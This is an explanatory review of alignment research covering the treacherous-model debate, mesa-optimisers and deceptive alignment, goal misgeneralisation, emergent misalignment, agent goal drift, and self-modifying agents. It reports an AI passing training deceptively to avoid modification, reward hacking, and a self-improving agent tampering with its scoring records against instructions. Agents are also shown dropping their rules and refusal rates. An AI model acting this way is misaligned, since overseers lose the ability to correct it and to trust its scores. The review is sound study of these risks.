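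Their theorem on bad events compares two probabilities. Let $B$ be any event within the first $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability if the engineer had made every choice. Let $E$ be the event that the true model always stays in the leading group. Then, when the imitator is running,

$$P(B \text{ and } E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

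where $s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. As $p$ falls to zero, so does the bound. To cover the case where the true model drops out of the group, one has to add $\alpha/w$.

The bound shrinks extremely slowly as the engineer's own chance of causing the event falls. With three actions, 1,000 decisions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, it drops below 1 only if that chance is under one in $10^{180{,}000{,}000}$. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over short runs. While the true model is in the group, the probability that the imitator takes a given action itself is at most the engineer's probability of taking it, and so is the probability that it asks her and she chooses that action. Each decision therefore at most doubles the chance of a bad sequence, so over ten decisions a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most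 about one in a thousand. The theorem is better only over extremely long runs, because its requirement on $p$ tightens more slowly as $t$ grows.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The most important assumption is that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. A designer can make the assumption more plausible by admitting more programs, but a class broad enough to include the engineer will probably also include programs like B. To make the imitator computable, Cohen and colleagues suggest admitting only programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input, but this restriction may exclude a human demonstrator.

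The designer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on how to estimate $w$. The bound on bad events also requires that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. The bound only compares the imitator with the engineer, so it gives no protection if she is likely to flood the valley.

The price is paid in questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

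$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right] \le s$$

The imitator may never stop asking questions, but they have to become rarer. With the numbers used for the dam, $s$ is about $7\times10^{19}$, which would allow more than a hundred questions a second since the Big Bang. If the designer keeps $\alpha$ at a fixed fraction of $w$, each extra bit in the description of the engineer multiplies $s$ by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest that having the demonstrator make every choice for an initial period would usually help, by ruling out many wrong models early.

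In practice, the imitator can do far better than the bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated one that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It used about half a million models of the human agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. But each model was a list of 12 probabilities, so none could have contained an optimiser.

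### The dispute over the number of questions

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) presented the result as a limit on what nested optimisers could accomplish, but warned that eliminating them in practice might not be easy. Christiano replied that if only one of $N$ hypotheses is true and the others take turns to go wrong, the imitator might have to ask about $N$ times to eliminate them. Cohen agreed that his bound was no better than that, but he found the case "preposterous" as a picture of the real world, where most wrong models fail early. He also expected treacherous models to misbehave at the same few important moments, so that one question could eliminate many of them. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid any moment when the imitator was likely to ask.

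They also disagreed about which programs are shorter. Cohen's best guess was that a treacherous model is longer than the true one, because it has to compute the right answer and decide when to depart from it, like the 14-bit program that stops alternating. Christiano objected that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can search for a much longer program and then run it, so the shortest way to get an accurate model of the engineer might involve an optimiser. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised to find a treacherous one 100 bits shorter than the true one. The treacherous model would then have $2^{100}$ times the weight, and if the number of questions grew in proportion, there would be far too many to ask.

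In the same thread, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer questions, for yes-or-no decisions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. Suppose all the malign hypotheses together have weight at most $\epsilon$, and the true one has at least $\delta$. The predictor acts only when the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $\epsilon$, so the malign hypotheses can never decide which answer it acts on. Otherwise it asks. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem of how many questions are needed in that setting, and he expected it to extend to demonstrators who do act at random. But the number still depends on $\epsilon/\delta$, and he thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is $2^{100}$ or more. He also wondered whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many such systems might stop to ask at the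 same moment.

Cohen and Hutter later defended imitation on more general grounds. They argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating very poorly and would be easy to tell from a human. This is a good reason to expect an accurate imitator to behave safely, but it is a weaker answer to Christiano's scenario, in which the imitation is excellent until the one decision that matters.

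Kosoy's method and Cohen and colleagues' imitator also have to consult many hypotheses at every decision. Christiano pointed out that training a neural network is more like searching for the single best hypothesis and then running only that one, which leaves no other hypothesis whose predictions could differ.

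## A neural network trained on a fixed objective

Suppose a developer wants a neural network to run the dam. She writes a loss function $L$, which scores the network's decisions so that lower is better, and a training program then adjusts the network's parameters in small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the program moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and $\eta$ sets how far. Engineers call this gradient descent.

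Training therefore has the same structure as a goal lock. The loss function is part of the training program, and the network can't change it. The parameters can change, although the training program makes the changes. The 2013 critic's argument applies here too, because a fixed loss determines what training selects for but not what the resulting network pursues.

### Two objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how a second objective could enter. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, even though it usefully keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching.

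Training is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is what training selects for, and the mesa-objective is what the network itself searches for. They write the relationship as

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

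where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy of a network with parameters $\theta$, and $O_{\text{base}}$ can be the loss with its sign reversed. Training picks the parameters whose policy does best on $O_{\text{base}}$, while the network picks the policy that does best on $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training never looks at $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly and judges it only by the behaviour it leads to.

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will get identical rewards. If she puts them in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to a door and the second to the furniture. Making the mesa-objective match the base objective is called inner alignment. Choosing a base objective that captures what people want is called outer alignment, and a designer who locks a utility function in ring 0 also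 has to solve this problem.

### What favours an inner search

Many tasks don't need a search. A short list of rules is enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so nothing in training favours a more elaborate method. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful when situations vary a lot, and they offer a simple model of why.

Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. Training spreads what remains over all $N$ situations, so each one receives

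$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training does best with the $x$ that makes this largest. If $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$ (both invented), the best value is $x = N/2$:

| Kinds of situation | Bits of search by the network, per situation | Bits of tuning by training, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | About 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is rarely true. A rule of thumb that works in most weather would let training tune the network for many situations at once, and the network would need to search less than the table suggests.

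A search can also be a compact way to store good behaviour. Directions through one long maze take up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training that strongly favours short programs might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze. Training a network to predict people could also lead to search, because people plan, and a network that can model their planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.

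Other features of training make an inner search less likely. Searching takes time, so a penalty on slow networks favours rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent also needs a path along which each small change improves the score, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless. A developer could further reduce the benefit of an inner search by building a search into the system herself or keeping the tasks narrow.

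### How a wrong objective passes training

Three cleaning robots, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, would all do well in training:

| What the robot searches for | Why it cleans in training | When it stops cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to sweep a dusty floor | Sweeping makes the floor clean | It discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again |
| Dust inside its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest place to find dust | It finds the soil in a potted plant |
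| As little stuff in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns where the dirt goes |

The sweeper and the dust collector pursue proxies, which are goals that correlated with a clean floor during training. The third robot behaves well only because its world model is mistaken, so improving the model would make the robot behave worse. A network may also be too small to represent the base objective exactly, in which case it will pursue an approximation at best.

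Training data often fits both a proxy objective and the intended one. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does, a network whose objective is to have the button pressed will behave exactly like one whose objective is to have light. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because only one of the objectives that fit the data is the right one.

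They also argue that proxies take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. A proxy also needs fewer supporting parts in the network, so gradient descent may well find it first.

The developer can search for situations where the proxies and the base objective diverge, and train on those. But if the base objective takes 40 bits to describe, there are about a trillion shorter descriptions. She wouldn't need a trillion situations, because one situation can rule out many rival objectives at once, but she would need to know which situations to choose.

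### Deceptive alignment

Enough training of this kind ought to remove most proxies. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way in which a wrong objective might survive it, which they call deceptive alignment. The network behaves well because it understands that training will otherwise change it. They give three conditions:

1. The network's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters, so that it has a stake in what its later versions do.
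2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can stop the training itself.

The paper's example is an agent that runs five times on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training covers only the first two runs, and changes the agent's goal to A if it goes to B in either of them. An agent that goes straight to B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. An agent that can't tell which run it is in does best by choosing at random in each run, going to B a little more than half the time. It can then expect about 1.1 visits to B, compared with one if it always goes there.

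This is Omohundro's argument about protecting goals applied to a network in training, except that the developers never chose the goal the network protects.

The condition about later versions is the least certain. Developers often score each episode separately, which gives a network no direct reward for having an objective that extends to the next one. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such an objective, and suggest that tasks with lasting consequences might. They call their work speculative. Deception also takes computing time, since the network has to keep checking for a chance to defect. But a deceptive network might be simpler, because it can get information about the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about much the same comparison when they discussed treacherous models of the engineer.

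### A wrong goal without a demonstrated search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example of a misaligned mesa-optimiser. Experiments soon produced a partial example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

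The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents keep their skills in the new situation but pursue a goal other than the intended one.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), measured the failure. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

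Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find it anywhere. This remedy requires developers to know that they should vary the coin's position. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had designed the experiment around it.

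Another of the experiments resembles the case of the stair designer. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded them only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had come to pursue a useful subgoal, collecting keys, for its own sake.

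These agents pursued wrong goals, but as Langosco and colleagues point out, the experiments don't show that any of them searched for a way to achieve one. An agent that keeps moving right and jumping over things could be acting out of habit. Their formal test for whether an agent has a goal compares how well its path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits an arbitrary policy. They could run this test in a small grid world, but it quickly becomes impractical in anything larger.

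It is also unclear which part of the agent the wrong goal belonged to. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. Training on the same reward had therefore given the actor and critic different proxies.

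### A search without a clearly wrong goal

Other researchers have looked inside trained networks for evidence of planning. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in world model or planning procedure. They required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. To read its plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. From the activity at each square, the probes could predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Over successive steps of computation, the plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets,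 and the agent dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. By editing the activity, the researchers could steer the agent into a different plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's plans reached about 50 moves ahead. The network also walked in circles before touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points with every step. When they made it wait six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared, which suggests that it had been circling to gain time to plan. They found no sign that it compared the values of several plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense.

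A year later, many of the same researchers identified 59 channels in the network that store planned paths (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Erasing the information these channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network extends paths from both ends, passes negative values back from obstacles so that bad paths shrink, and lets competing paths suppress each other until the strongest wins.

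They conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The evidence that it plans is strong, but it is less clear whether the strength of a path counts as an explicitly represented objective, which the 2019 definition requires.

The network's values do differ from the reward it was trained on, though harmlessly. The reward penalises every step, but the strength of a path does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. It still puts the boxes on the targets, so this inner search has nothing a developer would call a wrong goal.

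Networks trained for practical use can also look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally combines this network with a hand-written search, so they tested the network alone, on 22,500 puzzles that a weaker version couldn't solve. They replaced the network's activity on a single square with activity from a slightly altered board. When they did this on the square where the player would move after the move being chosen, the average effect was large enough to cut a 50% chance of choosing the right move to about 13%. The largest effect on any unrelated square would have cut it to about 37%. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

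*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A network may therefore contain a search without always acting on its result. None of this work found Leela planning towards any goal other than playing good chess.

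### Bad behaviour that spreads

The most striking results since 2025 come from language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for help with code, answered with code that contained security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

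According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect is not limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports more of it after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

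Later experiments have repeated the result on newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four model families tested. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty, in a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

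The effect can also follow reward hacking, as MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the developers measure success. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when a model began to hack its reward, but not in models that never learned to hack. Models that hacked under a prompt presenting hacking as acceptable had about as little misalignment as those that never learned. Training a model beforehand on documents that taught it that hacking was acceptable did not protect it, although the model did come to express that belief.

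None of these experiments shows that a model searches internally for a harmful outcome. The models behave harmfully outside their training examples, but whether they have acquired a goal is debatable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but varies from one question to the next, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which answers will go wrong. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have traced the effect to features inside the network that represent personas. A model that has learned to play a bad character may behave badly in many situations without planning towards anything.

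The cause also differs from CoinRun's. Rewarding the coin was sensible, whereas here the training itself rewarded bad code, bad advice or cheating. The locked objective was already faulty, and the damage spread surprisingly far. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports the criticism that such narrow data is a poor stand-in for full training, which would mix in harmless examples.

### Whether reward is a target at all

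In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to want reward. On his account, the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The CoinRun agent received 10 points after running right, which made it more likely to run right again. This process doesn't have to give the network a desire for points or coins.

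The objection correctly describes how reinforcement learning works, and it counts against anyone who assumes that a powerful agent will inevitably try to seize its own reward button. It counts much less against Hubinger and colleagues, who also say that a trained network's objective can be quite different from the one it was trained on. On either view, a developer can't find out what a network pursues by reading its loss function. Turner and Hubinger's group disagree more about what developers should aim for. Hubinger's group treats a match with the base objective as success, while Turner would judge a training signal by the values it produces, whether or not they resemble the signal.

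Turner did not claim that a network could never acquire the goal of scoring well. Reward hacking shows that training can strengthen computations that exploit the scoring, which is at least a step towards that goal.

### Whether counting objectives is evidence

In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to the argument that wrong objectives outnumber right ones. They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to answer a set of yes-or-no questions and now faces 20 new ones. There are $2^{20}$ possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training data, and only one is completely right. If every set were equally likely, the network would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right one. Real networks often do very well on such tests, because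 training strongly favours some solutions over others.

Defenders of the argument, including Evan Hubinger, replied that one should count the parameter settings or short programs that produce each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. That removes the absurd prediction, since a simple rule corresponds to many more parameter settings than an arbitrary one. But the conclusion then depends on how much of the parameter space leads to right objectives and how much to wrong ones, which nobody has measured for a large network.

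The number of objectives that fit the training data is therefore poor evidence of how likely the network is to learn a wrong one. It does show that the data can't determine which objective the network learns, so that depends on which one training tends to produce. In CoinRun, the network learned the proxy, but adding a few training levels with the coin moved from its usual place changed the result.

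### Many drives and no single goal

A further objection is that a network may have no mesa-objective. Turner and Pope, among others, have proposed that training produces many separate drives, which they call shards. Training strengthens each shard in particular circumstances, and the shard is active mainly in similar ones. On this view, the agent in the maze is drawn to keys and, less strongly, to chests, but has no single objective that ranks every outcome.

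Several of the experiments fit this picture. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic favoured different destinations, and Leela looks ahead more in some positions than in others. The best example is probably *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which reports an attempt to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding examples, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight test questions were again misaligned.

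If networks are generally like this, deceptive alignment becomes less likely, because a drive that only operates in one context is a poor basis for a plan that spans all of training. The usual reply is that more capable agents will have to settle conflicts between their drives to carry out long plans, and may become more coherent as they do. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but call for more work on whether that is true.

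An incoherent collection of drives could still be harmful. It would also be harder to test, because the developer would have to reproduce the circumstances that set off each drive.

### Where the parallel with the goal lock fails

The house-building AI could adopt a stair designer, store it and never look at it again, but gradient descent changes the whole network thousands or millions of times. If a mesa-objective leads to bad decisions in training, the loss rises and the next steps weaken whatever caused those decisions. A mesa-objective has to survive all of these changes, which is an advantage of training over an unsupervised store of procedures.

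The protection depends on behaviour, though. Let $\phi$ be the parameters that encode the network's objective. If the network is deceptively aligned and behaves perfectly throughout training, then small changes to $\phi$ have no effect on its decisions, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = 0$$

and gradient descent leaves $\phi$ alone. Hubinger and colleagues say that the objective then "crystallises", apart from random drift and any general pressure to keep the network small or fast. The same holds for a drive that no training example sets off. An update can even make things worse, by teaching a network that has just misbehaved to plan more carefully next time.

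Gradient descent also lacks the foresight that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses to reject harmful changes to itself. The training program has no goals of its own. It measures the loss on the examples it has and adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

The lock also constrains a trained network less than it constrains the ring-0 reservoir AI. The reservoir AI consults $U$ at every decision, so a part of the AI with a rival goal has to falsify predictions or hide options to get round it. Once a network's training ends, nothing in the system computes its loss function $L$, so the network can pursue electricity for years without altering $L$, feeding it false data or even containing a copy of it. There is also no host in the 2013 critic's sense, because the mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a fragment hidden inside a mind with better goals.

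A low training loss could rule out a second goal only if it implied good behaviour in situations that training never sampled. Researchers could try to prove that the trained network stays within an acceptable margin of the base objective on every input it might receive, or that it contains no search for any other objective. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the second proof would require a formal specification of optimisation, which did not exist.

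## A language-model agent with fixed weights and editable memory and code

After training a language model, a company usually freezes the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusted), so the model learns nothing lasting from its conversations. But many developers now build agents around such models and let the agents keep notes, save procedures and sometimes edit the program that runs them.

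This design is close to the January 2013 proposal, in which an AI with fixed code would improve only through a database that could include reasoning methods. One difference is that the fixed part here is a trained network rather than handwritten code, so it may already pursue something its developers didn't intend.

### The layers of an agent

Suppose the engineers at the reservoir hand the dam over to a language-model agent. It has five layers:

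| Layer | What it holds | Who can change it during use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever the model learned in training | Nobody |
| Instructions | The task, the rules and the agent's character | The engineers, and sometimes the agent |
| Memory | Facts, preferences and lessons from past work | The agent |
| Skills and tools | Written procedures and small programs | The agent |
| Main program | The code that calls the model and carries out its decisions | The engineers, and in a few systems the agent |

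OpenClaw, an agent program published on GitHub, keeps several of these layers in ordinary files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and the limits on its behaviour, and MEMORY.md is its long-term memory. Skills can include scripts, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that the scripts run directly on the user's machine without the model inspecting them.

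Notes and instructions have an effect only when the model reads them. If $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, the agent's action at time $t$ is

$$a_t = f_\theta(p,\ m_t,\ x_t)$$

where $p$ is the instructions, $m_t$ is whatever the agent has retrieved from its memory and skills, and $x_t$ is the current task with its history. Freezing $\theta$ fixes how the model responds to any given text, but not which texts it will read next month. A processor's circuits are fixed too, and it can run any program. The memory therefore resembles the interpreted layer that Omohundro expected an AI to build on top of its locked code.

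Some researchers lock the instructions as well. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), no agent could write to its own SOUL.md, a precaution against the personality drift that an earlier author had documented. This is a small-scale goal lock. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that without such a lock, an attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads to make it edit the file.

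### Where the goal is kept

Locking the instruction file protects the agent's goal only if the goal is in the file. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, observes that higher-level instructions and training shape a model's output, as well as the goal given in its prompt. He imagines telling an AI that its top goal is to shut down quickly and that, if it can't, it should do some other job. If the AI was trained to complete every objective it receives, it may finish the other job before shutting down.

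Experiments with coding agents support him. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put a rule in an agent's AGENTS.md file and gave the agent twelve programming tasks in a row, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it was deliberately breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule was to protect security and the comments contained arguments for speed, it drifted much less.

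Nobody had edited the file. The likely explanation is that training had given the model a preference for security, which the comments brought out. But Saebo and colleagues did little to test causes, and some of the comments looked like official compliance notices, so an agent might reasonably have concluded that its instructions were out of date. Models also differed, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from a rule that protected users' privacy.

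What an agent did earlier in a task can also change what it pursues later. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had language models manage a simulated share portfolio with the goal of reducing emissions, but instructed them to pursue profit first as a means to that goal. After 16 rounds of pursuing profit, GPT-4o mini often failed to return to the original goal, much as the agents in the maze experiments kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

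To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

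Newer models do much better on a similar test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 rounds, despite messages urging it to do otherwise. But several of them strayed from the goal when they were given the conversation history of GPT-4o mini after it had drifted and had to continue from there, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

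Menon and colleagues also rewrote the instructions after 15 rounds, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

So a language-model agent has no single component equivalent to the utility function $U$ in ring 0. How it ranks outcomes depends on its weights, its instructions and its history, and how much each matters varies between models. If one of these is locked, the others can still change the ranking. An accurate instruction file is also weak evidence of what the agent is pursuing.

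### An agent that rewrites its own program

Some agents can change their main program as well as their notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own Python code, including its tools and the steps by which it uses a language model. Zhang and colleagues consider the original Gödel machine's proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each new version on programming tasks instead:

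1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

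The language model stays frozen throughout, and the agents can't change the tests or the rules for choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came entirely from changes to the code around the model, such as a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The changes also improved results with models that weren't used to develop them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

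Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but they did find variants that raised their scores without behaving as intended. In a separate experiment, they scored agents on whether they stopped the language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. One variant earned a perfect score after only two modifications without solving the problem. It had interfered with the records used for scoring, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

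The agent could not change the scoring code, and the researchers had hidden it during the rewriting because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. But the scoring code relied on evidence from a part of the system that the agent could edit, like the reservoir AI's gauges. The variant did not need a second goal to do this, because a process that selects for a high score will favour any change that raises it.

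A second goal could still get in, because the tests measure only whether an agent can solve the tasks. Suppose a rewrite added an instruction to favour one company's software wherever possible. If the instruction didn't affect the score, the system wouldn't select against it, and descendants would inherit it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, similar to the small guardian program proposed for ring 0 in 2012. Some other systems keep fewer parts fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while it works on a task, which leaves less opportunity to test a change before the agent relies on it.

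### Falling safety scores with fixed weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. They divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). Changing the model means changing its weights, but the other three can change while the weights stay fixed.

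Two of the experiments compared an agent's response to requests for harmful code before and after it had improved itself:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The agent in the memory experiment had spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. A strategy such as "find a way to complete the task" is useful for repairing software but harmful when somebody asks for a virus.

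In the workflow experiment, a search for better results on programming problems produced a routine that makes three attempts and combines them into a final answer. The routine looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. If the routine always chose an answer over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. With independent attempts and a 36.3% refusal rate for each, that would happen in $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of cases, close to the 5.6% measured. Three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that refusals can drop sharply without any change in the model's goals.

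Memory can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong measure of success. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety scores held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had agreed to an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions for each safety check.

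They got similar results when they gave seven leading models invented histories of sales, service, medical and financial work. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business by doing what had earned good ratings in the histories. Without the histories, they never did this. But the researchers had written the histories to make the wrong lesson tempting, so the figure doesn't show how often models would learn it from ordinary work.

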